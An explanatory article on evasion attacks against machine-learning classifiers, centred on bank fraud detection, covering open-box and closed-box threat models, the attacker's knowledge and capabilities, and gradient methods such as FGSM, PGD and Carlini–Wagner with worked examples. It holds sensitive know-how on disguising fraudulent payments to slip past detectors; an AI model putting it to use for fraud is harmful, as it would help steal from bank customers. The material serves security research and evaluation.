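# Open-box and closed-box evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers, with bank fraud detection as the main case

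## Classifiers, anomaly detectors and evasion

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to an advertisement until it gets through the filter, or a fraudster might make a payment from a stolen account look like the customer's own so that the bank's detector doesn't flag it. Researchers group these attacks by what the attacker knows. In an open-box attack, which most of the literature calls "white-box", the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a closed-box or "black-box" attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or trains a substitute model to imitate it. Bank fraud detection is a good case for studying both, because fraudsters have a financial incentive to learn how the detector works.

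### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or fraudulent and genuine payments. It works on features, which are numerical measurements of the input. For a bank transfer, these might be the amount, the hour of the day and whether the customer has paid the same beneficiary before. During training, an algorithm uses past examples to adjust the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed while the classifier handles new inputs, until someone retrains it.

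The output is usually a score rather than a verdict. The bank picks a threshold and flags every payment whose score lies above it. Linear classifiers show this most simply. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define one by a weight for each feature and a threshold *T*. The score of an input *x* with *n* features is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

and the classifier flags *x* when *s*(*x*) > *T*. They call the distance between the score and the threshold the gap. For a flagged input, it is the amount by which an attacker has to bring the score down.

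An invented detector with two features shows how this works. The first feature is the payment's size as a multiple of the customer's usual payment, and it has weight 1. The second is 1 if the beneficiary is new and 0 otherwise, and it has weight 2. The threshold is 4. A payment of three times the usual size to a new beneficiary scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the detector flags it. The same payment to a familiar beneficiary scores 3 and passes. Neural networks and collections of decision trees compute their scores in far more complicated ways, but they also end by comparing the score with a threshold.

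A fraud detector can miss a fraud or raise a false alarm on a genuine payment, and moving the threshold trades one error against the other. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports this trade-off for a spam filter run on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. When a lost legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as a delivered spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked two legitimate ones. When it counted as a thousand times as bad, the filter missed 165 and wrongly blocked one. The mathematics doesn't determine where to set the threshold, which is a business decision.

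A detector's precision is the share of the items it flags that are fraud, and its recall is the share of all frauds that it flags. In an example from *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, investigators check 100 cards in a day and find 40 of them fraudulent, out of 50 fraudulent cards in all. Precision that day is 40/100, or 0.4, and recall is 40/50, or 0.8.

High precision is hard to reach because fraud is rare. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied European card data covering more than 75 million online transactions, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. At that rate, a million payments contain 2,000 frauds. A detector that caught 90% of them and raised a false alarm on only 1% of genuine payments would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 9,980 false ones, a precision of about 15%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a detector that flagged nothing would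 be right 99.8% of the time. Researchers therefore often vary the threshold across its whole range, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve (PR-AUC). A high value means that the detector ranks frauds above almost all genuine payments.

### Labelled fraud and unusual behaviour

Detectors differ in the data they learn from. A supervised classifier trains on past transactions labelled fraudulent or genuine and learns what separates the two groups. These labels can be wrong. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how a card issuer gets them. Investigators label the few payments they check, customers dispute others weeks later, and after a set period the system counts every remaining payment as genuine. A fraud that both the bank and the customer miss therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

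An anomaly detector can do without labels. It learns what is usual, scores how far each new input departs from that, and flags the highest scores. There are several common designs:

- A customer profile summarises how an account holder has behaved in the past, and the score of a new payment is its distance from that summary.
- An isolation forest cuts the data up at random, many times over, and gives high scores to the records that end up alone after only a few cuts.
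- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress ordinary records and rebuild them, so that a record it rebuilds badly counts as anomalous.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of fraud, so it can flag a scheme that nobody has seen before. However, it measures only how unusual a transaction is. A customer's first holiday abroad may score high, while a theft that resembles the weekly shopping scores low. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that supervised methods are by far the more popular in research on card fraud, and that several studies found random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to perform best. Banks use both approaches, along with fixed rules written by their staff.

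### The path of a payment

Suppose someone pays an online shop €400 by card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the stages such a payment goes through, based on a system their industrial partner runs every day.

The terminal first checks the card's status, the available balance, the spending limit and, for a chip card, the PIN, all within milliseconds. The payment then goes through blocking rules, which are if-then statements that refuse a payment outright using only the information in the payment request. For example, a rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. This example is invented because the real rules are confidential. The rules must be fast and almost never stop a genuine customer. If no rule blocks the payment, the bank authorises it.

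The bank then compares the payment with the customer's history by computing aggregated features, which draw on several transactions at once. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues list those they built for a large banking group's online transfers, including the number of transfers and the total spent over the last hour, day and 30 days, the distance of the amount from the customer's average, and whether the beneficiary's account or the internet address is new. A €400 payment is unremarkable by itself, but may look suspicious if the customer has never spent more than €50 online or has already made six payments that morning. Aggregated features also make the two kinds of detector less distinct, because a supervised classifier that takes the distance from a customer's average as an input also measures departures from habit.

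Aggregated features also matter for evasion. A customer, or a fraudster posing as one, supplies only the raw transaction data (amount, beneficiary, time and connection). The bank computes the other features, partly from past payments that nobody can change. Carminati and colleagues point out that an attacker may therefore calculate an ideal set of aggregated features that no real transaction would produce.

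Next, the system scores the payment. Some scores come from hand-written rules, such as one that assigns 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. The rest come from the trained model, which can combine many features in ways no investigator would think to write as a rule. A payment with a low score goes through. One with a high score may become an alert, and an investigator then calls the cardholder to ask about it. If the cardholder reports fraud, the bank blocks the card and the investigator checks its other recent transactions.

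In this design, the detector scores a payment after authorisation, so the first fraudulent payment may already have gone through, and the detector prevents later ones. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes scoring in "near real-time", soon enough to block the card before further fraud. It adds that recent systems may send the riskiest cases directly to the cardholder, for instance by text message, without waiting for an investigator. A bank that scores transfers before releasing them can refuse the first fraudulent one.

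Calling customers is slow, so investigators can examine only a small share of transactions, called the alert budget. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, in agreement with their partner, assumed a budget of 100 cards a day. One of their data sets holds more than 54 million transactions from ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about 360 of these are fraudulent, though on fewer cards, since thieves often use a card more than once. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore define an alert by rank. The system orders the day's transactions by score and passes the top *k* to the investigators, where *k* is the number they can check. The threshold is the score of the *k*-th transaction. They concede that real systems raise alerts as payments arrive, without first ranking a whole day's transactions.

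When a bank ranks payments by how suspicious they look, a fraudulent payment can escape investigation by looking less suspicious than the payments that fill the investigators' day. On a busy day, this is easier than looking legitimate.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion does not change the model. The invented detector gave a score of 5 to a payment of three times the usual size to a new beneficiary. Reducing the payment to 1.9 times the usual size lowers the score to 3.9, below the threshold of 4, with the same weights. The attacker avoids detection but steals less. Lowd and Meek describe the same trade-off in card fraud, where giving up certain purchases lowers both the risk of detection and the reward. Dalvi and colleagues include the trade-off in their definition of the attacker, who alters an input only if the gain from success exceeds the loss from making the alteration.

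Attackers can evade a classifier without doing any mathematics. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers in 2005 began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded by adding software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the distorted lettering that websites use to block bots.

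*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. A poisoner inserts or alters training examples or their labels, which damages the model's parameters. In a bank, evasion can also act as poisoning, because a detector that retrains on recent payments may learn from earlier evasions as examples of genuine behaviour.

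Model theft, or model extraction, also happens after training, but the attacker is trying to get the model's parameters, its architecture or a working copy. This does not by itself get a fraudulent payment past the detector. It can help with later evasion, though an attacker seldom needs the whole model for that. Lowd and Meek's attacker tries to learn only enough to find an input that passes and is close to the one the attacker would prefer to send.

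Every detector misses some frauds that nobody tried to disguise, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude these ordinary errors from the field. They are hard to distinguish from evasion in practice, because a bank that finds a missed fraud in its records often cannot tell whether the thief studied the detector or was lucky. Card data also change constantly, partly because customers spend differently during the holidays and partly because fraudsters try new schemes. Engineers treat both kinds of change as "concept drift" and respond by retraining. Dalvi and colleagues objected that methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier, as an adversary's changes do.

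### Early history

Research on evasion developed mainly around spam. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988, but Dalvi and colleagues gave the problem its first systematic treatment in 2004, as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows the classifier completely. They named fraud detection among the fields with the same difficulty. In their simplest experiment, the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, which raised the number of spam messages the filter missed from 94 of 481 to all 481. A year later, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and replaced it with an attacker who sends messages to a test account and watches which ones the filter blocks. Both papers dealt mainly with linear classifiers. Attacks on more complex models followed in 2013, when two groups independently used the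 gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used it against detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was published in 2013 and posted as a preprint four years later. Christian Szegedy and colleagues used it against neural networks that recognise images, with alterations too slight for a person to notice. The image results drew so much attention that many later papers date the whole field from them, a mistake that Biggio and Roli corrected. When Carminati and colleagues attacked bank fraud detectors in 2020, they knew of no earlier work that had applied these algorithms to fraud.

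## What the attacker knows: open box, closed box and the cases between

In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues define open-box and closed-box attacks more exactly and add a middle category. A white-box (open-box) attacker has full knowledge, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings engineers choose before training. A black-box (closed-box) attacker has minimal or no knowledge, and may be able to send inputs to the model and read its predictions but knows nothing else about how the bank trained it. A grey-box attacker is in between, and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data similar to the training data and know which features the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as important in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where software computes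 features from raw records before training.

OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of a software-security organisation's guide to attacks on AI, also calls the two extremes "perfect-knowledge" and "zero-knowledge".

The NIST definitions are inconsistent about an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data. This attacker is grey-box under the general definition, but the passage on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters, so this attacker would be white-box. The second definition suits evasion better, because a trained model's score depends only on its parameters and the input. Anyone who knows that the invented detector has weights 1 and 2 and threshold 4 can work out how it will classify any set of feature values, whatever data the bank trained it on. An open-box evasion attack therefore requires the model and its parameters but not the training data.

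### A list of things to know

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge as a list of four items. Carminati and colleagues added a fifth for banking:

- *D*, the training data
- *X*, the feature set, which in a bank includes the way raw payments become aggregated features
- *f*, the learning algorithm and the error measure it minimises
- *w*, the trained parameters and the hyperparameters
- *H*, the victim's past transactions

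The last item matters because an attacker can't calculate a payment's score from the parameters alone. The invented detector flags a payment to a new beneficiary if it is more than twice the size of the customer's usual payment. An attacker who knows this rule still can't tell whether the limit is €100 or €1,000 without knowing what the customer usually spends.

Carminati and colleagues gave four hypothetical attackers different parts of the list:

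| Their name for the attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | Victim's past transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes | all |
| Grey-box | no | yes | no | no | one month |
| Black-box with data | yes | no | no | no | all |
| Black-box | no, but has other data | no | no | no | one month |

The open-box attacker might be an intern who collected everything while working at the bank. The "other data" in the last row could be an old leaked dataset or one from another institution. A month of history is a small amount of data, since even among customers who made more than five transactions a month, the median was 11.

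Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, consider even that month too much to assume. Getting it may mean infecting the victim's device with malware, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. Some detectors also use the payment terminal's history, which isn't stored on the customer's device. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* knows how the bank designs its features and roughly what kind of model it uses, but doesn't know the model's weights or the card's history. To support this assumption, the paper cites earlier research in which most fraudsters' first payment with a stolen card seemed unrelated to the cardholder's habits. The disagreement partly reflects the type of fraud. A stolen card number comes with no record of past transactions, but Carminati and colleagues studied online transfers, where a thief who logs in as the customer can read that record in the banking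 application.

Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so has some idea of its training data and features. Without that, the attacker wouldn't know which changes could affect the output. For example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a malware detector that analyses programs as they run, so the attacker must at least know that the detector uses behaviour. Likewise, anyone can guess that a fraud detector uses the amount of a payment.

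Because knowledge has several components, it is not always possible to say which of two attackers knows more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper), worked out an ordering for attacks on image classifiers. In their ordering, one piece of information dominates another if whoever has the first can derive the second. Parameters dominate scores, because anyone who has the parameters can compute the score of any input, and scores dominate labels for the same reason. But neither scores nor architecture dominates the other, and the same is true of training data and parameters. It is also impossible to rank an attacker who has a bank's training data against one who has its feature list.

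Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared the published success rates of attacks on undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An attack that used only the predicted labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, and attacks that used the parameters succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Some attackers had neither the target's parameters nor its answers, but knew its training data and training procedure. Three such attacks had average success rates of 72%, 80% and 93%, and a fourth had a rate of 19%. The attacks differed in how much they could alter an image and in which models they targeted, so these figures don't isolate the effect of knowledge. They do show that knowing an attack is "closed-box" is little help in predicting how often it will succeed.

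### Knowledge and capability

An attacker's capability is what the attacker can change or submit. Biggio and Roli keep it apart from knowledge in their mathematics. Starting from an input *x*, the attacker's problem is to

choose *x*′ in Φ(*x*) to maximise *A*(*x*′, θ)

Here θ is the attacker's knowledge, Φ(*x*) is the set of altered inputs the attacker can produce, and *A* measures how well an altered input serves the attacker's goal. More knowledge lets the attacker estimate *A* better, and more capability enlarges Φ(*x*).

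A bank employee might know every parameter of the detector but be unable to submit a fraudulent payment because they have no access to any customer's account. A thief with hundreds of stolen cards can submit many payments without knowing anything about the detector.

Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a card payment into those the attacker controls, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the attacker doesn't know, such as features computed from the card's history. However, an attacker can change a feature without knowing its value. For example, each new payment raises the customer's 30-day total. *Technical Report* (2018), which presents a framework called FAIL for describing partial knowledge, gives a similar example in which posting tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes any feature based on the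 number of tweets.

Vassilev and colleagues classify query access as a capability, although attackers use it mainly to gain knowledge. Knowledge can also replace queries. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that an attacker with complete knowledge of a classifier can build a copy and run it at will. The bank employee could therefore test any number of made-up payments at home, but could not send a real one from a customer's account.

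An attacker who knows the whole model may still not know the threshold. If the bank investigates the *k* highest-scoring payments of the day, the threshold depends on everyone else's payments. Those payments appear neither in the model's parameters nor in the victim's history, so an open-box attacker has to estimate the threshold from what is normal for the bank.

### What a query returns

Closed-box attackers also differ in what they learn from each query. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's numerical confidence, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label.

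Suppose an attacker reduces a payment to a new beneficiary from 3 times the usual size to 2.5 times, and the invented detector's score falls from 5 to 4.5. An attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped and by how much, while one who sees only "flagged" both times learns just that it was not enough. Attackers can make up for missing scores by sending more queries, using methods covered under closed-box attacks.

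*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), another survey, classifies 164 closed-box attacks on image classifiers. It adds an intermediate case in which the model returns scores for only its few most likely classes. This hardly matters for fraud detection, which usually has two classes. If the model gives a payment an 80% probability of being fraudulent, the probability that it is genuine must be 20%. The survey also separates attackers who can query the model before sending their final input from those who cannot and must rely on what they can learn elsewhere, for instance from a substitute model.

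The attacker may also get the answer late. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) examines this problem for software that watches an organisation's network for intruders. The software usually sends its alerts to security staff, so unless it also blocks suspicious traffic automatically, an intruder sees nothing until the staff react, which may take a long time. An attacker who can send unlimited inputs but cannot match them to outcomes gets no useful feedback.

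A bank that investigates payments after authorising them gives the thief similarly poor feedback. The thief may learn of an alert only when the card stops working, and after several payments it is unclear which one triggered it. If the card keeps working, the thief cannot tell whether a payment received a low score or the investigators had more suspicious ones to check that day.

### Hard cases

**A leaked dataset without the model.** Carminati and colleagues call this case "black-box with data", but "partial knowledge" is a better description because training data can reveal a great deal about a detector. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) sets out ten scenarios for attacks on models that use tabular data, including one where the attacker has the full training set but knows neither the architecture nor the hyperparameters. This attacker trains a substitute model. In a weaker version,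 the attacker has only part of the training set.

A leak of raw data may not reveal the features. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* describes an organisation that stores raw network traffic and computes its features just before training. If a bank did the same, a thief who stole its payment records would still have to guess how it aggregated them. The usefulness of data from another bank depends on how closely its customers resemble the target's, and on whether there is enough to train a useful substitute model. Suya and colleagues treat these two factors, quality and quantity, separately. They found no closed-box attacks designed for an attacker with plentiful data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this the most realistic situation.

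When many banks buy the same detector from one vendor, an attacker who obtains a copy can study it without alerting any bank. If the vendor delivers it with readable parameters, the attacker can carry out an open-box attack on that copy. A sealed copy, such as a model that runs inside a secure part of a processor, hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. Suya and colleagues count this as closed-box access, even though the attacker may physically have the hardware.

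Neither copy necessarily matches the detector in use. For network monitoring, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that the attacker must find out which product the target uses, pay for it and reproduce the target's environment, including any unusual settings. In banking, the differences would lie in each bank's own rules, threshold and retraining data. If a bank has customised the product heavily, the bought copy is only a substitute for its detector. An attacker who breaks into the vendor, however, may gain information about every customer's detector at once, a risk that an in-house model avoids.

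**An insider who knows only the features** has partial knowledge, like the grey-box attacker of Carminati and colleagues but without the month of transactions. The insider knows that the bank counts recent transfers over an hour, a day and 30 days, while an outsider might guess only that it counts them. The insider can therefore work out how a given payment would change each count, but can't calculate the features' current values without the victim's history. The insider also doesn't know the weights, so can't tell whether a new beneficiary raises the score more than a larger amount does.

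A bank's refusal message that reads "declined: new beneficiary" contains no score, but it gives the customer more information than a bare refusal because it names a feature. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, the message dominates a label, since it includes the refusal. It cannot be ranked against a score, because neither can be derived from the other. The attack is still closed-box, but a series of such messages could give the attacker part of the feature list. The reason may also come from a fixed rule rather than the model, in which case the message reveals something about the rule but nothing about the model's weights.

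A fraudster who learns only whether a payment went through has what the NIST taxonomy calls decision-based access, but in a form that is worse for the attacker than the usual laboratory version. Lunghi and colleagues model the bank's system as a set of rules and a classifier, and a payment passes only if both accept it, so a refusal doesn't show which of them rejected it. The fraudster may also lose the use of the card after a refusal. The next attempt then uses another card with a different history, so the two results can differ for reasons the fraudster cannot see. Every query is also a real fraud attempt, so the fraudster cannot practise first. In banks that run the classifier after authorisation, a payment that goes through has passed only the blocking rules and may still raise an alert.

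An attacker who starts with a closed box can sometimes recover the model's parameters by querying it. If the attacker could see the invented detector's scores, two payments would be enough. A payment of the usual size scores 1 if the beneficiary is familiar and 3 if the beneficiary is new, so the weights are 1 for size and 2 for a new beneficiary. Copies of more complex models are usually approximate, so an input that evades the copy may not evade the original.

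It is therefore clearer to apply the labels "open-box" and "closed-box" to stages of an attack than to attackers. The distinction also affects defence, because a limit on queries can slow an attacker who is copying the model but, as OWASP notes, offers no protection once the attacker is searching for evasive inputs on the copy. Retraining the original model may make the copy out of date.

### Why evaluators assume an open box

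Few real attackers have open-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call closed-box attacks the most practical kind. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* concludes that the most realistic attacker of a network detector knows some of the features, receives no feedback and has no access to the training data. Evaluators still often give their simulated attackers full knowledge because this approximates the worst case.

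The argument is that extra information cannot weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker is free to ignore it. If two attackers can make the same changes to an input, and the first knows everything the second knows and more, then

best success rate of the first ≥ best success rate of the second

A detector that withstands the best open-box attack will withstand every less informed attacker with the same capabilities, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what a thief might find out about it. Open-box testing is also convenient for a bank, which already has the model and can examine it without limit.

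In practice, evaluators seldom know the best possible attack, and the algorithm they run may miss evasive inputs that another would find. In the ImageNet comparison, the attack that used only labels slightly outperformed one that used the parameters (99.5% against 97.1%). Some defences also disrupt the gradients that many open-box attacks follow, but as OWASP points out, this doesn't affect closed-box attacks that use only inputs and outputs. An attacker who knows less may therefore evade a model that looked safe in an open-box test.

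The comparison also holds only when the attackers have equal capabilities. Carminati and colleagues considered, as a theoretical exercise, an internal attacker who injects aggregated features directly into the bank's system, which no customer can do. This attacker may succeed because of that extra capability as much as because of knowledge of the model.

A low evasion rate in a good open-box test suggests that weaker attackers would also struggle, but a high one doesn't show how much a typical thief could steal. Lunghi and colleagues accept the security principle that secrets may always leak, but argue that obtaining a detector's weights takes too much effort for ordinary card fraudsters to do at scale, and that the weights change over time anyway. Their argument is strongest for card fraud, which consists of many small thefts, and applies less to a single insider planning a few large transfers.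 Carminati and colleagues tested attackers at all four levels of knowledge and used the open-box result as an upper bound for the other three.

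## Open-box attacks: computing an evasive input from the model itself

An open-box attacker finds an evasive input by solving an optimisation problem, which researchers state in two ways. Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector flags *x* when *s*(*x*) > 0, and let *d*(*x*, *x*′) be the distance between the original input *x* and the altered input *x*′.

The first version looks for the smallest change that gets the input past the detector:

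minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *s*(*x*′) ≤ 0

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this version to compare models, since a model is harder to evade if the smallest successful change is large. The second version fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the lowest score within it:

minimise *s*(*x*′) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

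Biggio and colleagues prefer the second version because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. That version also works for an attacker who doesn't know the threshold and pushes the score as low as the budget allows.

The two versions are closely related. If an evaluator raises the budget until the lowest achievable score reaches zero, that budget is the size of the smallest successful change.

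### Measuring the size of a change

Both versions need a measure of distance. If δ = *x*′ − *x* is the list of changes to the features, the three most common measures are:

- L0, the number of features that change at all
- L2, the straight-line distance √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any single feature

Minimising L0 alters a few features, possibly by a lot. Minimising L2 tends to make smaller changes to more features, and minimising L∞ spreads the change as evenly as possible.

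These measures became popular in research on images, where a small distance usually means that a person can't see the difference. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that tables have no such intuitive measure of similarity. A change of 1 is tiny for an amount in euros but large for the number of transfers in the last hour. Researchers therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation before they measure distance.

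A budget on standardised features can be hard to interpret. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors of malicious network traffic and converted the budgets back into ordinary units. The features had been log-transformed and standardised, so an L∞ budget of 0.2 let the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5. Zaro considered the smaller budget plausible for a real attacker and kept the larger one as a stress test.

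Distance is also an imperfect proxy for what the attacker gives up by changing an input. A fraudster who halves a payment loses half the money, but one who sends it at a different hour may lose nothing. Kantchelian and colleagues allow for this by giving each feature its own weight in the L0 measure.

### A worked example

Consider an invented detector with three features and the score

*s* = 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* + 1.5*c* − 2.0

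The classifier flags any input with a score above 0. The attacker controls *a* and *b* but not *c*, and wants to get the input (2, 1, 1) through. Its score is 2.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 2.7. Since *c* is fixed, the changes to *a* and *b* must together lower the score by at least 2.7.

**Smallest L2 change.** The score falls fastest, per unit of distance, when the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose the attacker subtracts 1.2*t* from *a* and 0.8*t* from *b*. The score then falls by

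1.2 × 1.2*t* + 0.8 × 0.8*t* = 2.08*t*

Setting this equal to 2.7 gives *t* ≈ 1.30, so *a* falls by 1.56 and *b* by 1.04. The new input has (*a*, *b*) ≈ (0.44, −0.04), with *c* still at 1. The length of the change is 2.7/√2.08 ≈ 1.87.

**Smallest L∞ change.** The L∞ norm counts only the larger of the two changes, so the attacker does best by changing both features equally. Subtracting *t* from each lowers the score by (1.2 + 0.8)*t* = 2*t*, which gives *t* = 1.35 and the point (0.65, −0.35).

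**Smallest L0 change.** One feature is enough. Lowering *a* alone by 2.7/1.2 = 2.25 brings the score to zero, at (−0.25, 1).

All three answers are exactly on the threshold but are quite different inputs. They also contain negative values, which would be impossible if the features were counts or amounts. If *b* could not go below zero, the attacker would lower it to zero and take the rest of the reduction from *a*, ending at about (0.42, 0).

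In the budget version, the same arithmetic gives a lowest possible score of 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 for an L∞ budget of 1, so the detector still flags the input. With a budget of 2, the lowest score is 2.7 − 4 = −1.3, which leaves a margin in case the bank lowers its threshold. If the attacker could also change *c*, the smallest L2 change would fall from 1.87 to 2.7/√4.33 ≈ 1.30.

### Neural networks and the gradient

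The example was easy because the weights of a linear model are the same for every input. In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on the values of all the others. The attacker can still find the effect of a very small change at any input *x* by computing the gradient, ∇*s*(*x*), which lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights.

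Biggio and colleagues work this out for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit *k* computes an output *u*ₖ, between 0 and 1, from the features. The network then combines these outputs, with weights *w*ₖ, into a score *g* between 0 and 1. If *v*ₖᵢ is the weight of feature *i* in unit *k*, then

∂*g*/∂*x*ᵢ = *g*(1 − *g*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *u*ₖ(1 − *u*ₖ) *v*ₖᵢ

Each term in the sum is the effect of the feature on one hidden unit multiplied by that unit's effect on the output. Deeper networks need more multiplications of the same kind. Software for training neural networks already does this calculation to adjust the parameters. The attacker uses the same software but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input.

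The factor *g*(1 − *g*) is tiny when the network is confident (about 0.001 at *g* = 0.999). Steps proportional to the raw gradient would then barely change the input, so Biggio and colleagues rescale the gradient to a fixed length at each step.

#### One step

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses only the sign of each rate. As Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, write it, the altered input is

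*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

where *L* is the loss, the error measure that training minimises, and *y* is the correct label. For a fraudulent payment, the loss rises as the fraud score falls, so the same step is

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇*s*(*x*))

The attack moves every feature by the full budget ε in whichever direction lowers the score. In the worked example, the weights on both controllable features are positive, so a budget of 1.35 lowers each feature by 1.35, to (0.65, −0.35). For a linear model, this single step is the best possible attack within an L∞ budget.

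#### Many steps

For a curved score, the direction that lowers the score at the start may raise it further along. Suppose the score is

*s* = *a* + (*b* − 0.8)² − 0.2

so that *b* looks suspicious when it is either above or below 0.8. The input (1, 1) scores 0.84, and the L∞ budget is 1. Both rates are positive at the starting point, so the fast gradient sign method subtracts 1 from each feature and arrives at (0, 0). The score there is 0.44, and the detector still flags the input. The step has overshot the best value of *b*.

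Projected gradient descent takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ − α · sign(∇*s*(*x*ₖ)))

Here α is the step size, and *P* is a projection that moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With α = 0.2, the first step leads to (0.8, 0.8). The rate for *b* is now zero, so the next four steps change only *a*, and the attack ends at (0, 0.8) with a score of −0.2. The input passes, even though the same budget was too small for the single-step attack.

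The advantage of iterating depends on the step size. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network trained on a public collection of network traffic, and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. The single-step attack lowered this average to 71.3%. Ten steps of 0.10 lowered it to 67.4%, but ten steps of 0.01 lowered it only to 76.1%, a weaker result than the single-step attack's. They attribute this to the projection. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can't change a feature by more than 0.10, so the attack left much of the larger budgets unused.

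Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, found a more extreme case with loan data. An earlier gradient attack, which reduced its step size on a fixed schedule, left one network's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, so the network would have seemed robust if tested with that attack alone. Their version starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it only when progress stalls. It also keeps some momentum from earlier steps and tries a random starting point as well as the original input. With the same budget, it cut the network's accuracy to 0.2%.

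The direction of the change matters much more than its size. When Zaro moved every controllable feature up or down by 0.5 at random, a small convolutional network still detected 96.7% of malicious traffic records. Projected gradient descent, limited to changes of the same size, reduced detection to 22.0%. A transformer-based network still detected 82.4% under the same gradient attack.

#### The Carlini–Wagner objective

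Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to the problem of the smallest change in 2017. Their attack combines the size of the change and the score in a single quantity, a design that *ROAST* (2026), a paper on defending anomaly detectors, describes as optimising the two jointly. For a detector with two classes and the L2 measure, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(*s*(*x* + δ), −κ)

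The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The second penalises a high score, but lowering the score below −κ does not reduce the penalty further, so κ sets the margin by which the attacker wants to pass. The number λ balances the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest value that produces an evasive input.

The worked example shows why this search is necessary. With κ = 0 and λ = 1, the minimum is at δ = (−0.6, −0.4), where the score is still 1.66, because the penalty is too weak to produce a larger change. Once λ reaches about 2.6, the minimum lies on the threshold, at the same point (0.44, −0.04) as before. A neural network has no such formula for the minimum, so the attacker runs gradient descent on the whole expression for each value of λ.

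#### Where gradient attacks get stuck

All these methods look only at the immediate surroundings of the current point, so they can stop at a point where every small change raises the score even though a lower score exists elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues describe a related difficulty. The search may wander into a region with no training data, where the score is flat and says little about how legitimate inputs behave. They add a second term to the objective:

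minimise *s*(*x*′) − β*p*(*x*′)

where *p* estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around *x*′ and β sets how much this counts. The attacker usually needs a larger change to reach the same score, but is less likely to get stuck. He and colleagues keep the altered record close to real data in another way. They train a type of autoencoder on the table and make the changes to its compressed version of the record, which the autoencoder then expands into a full record.

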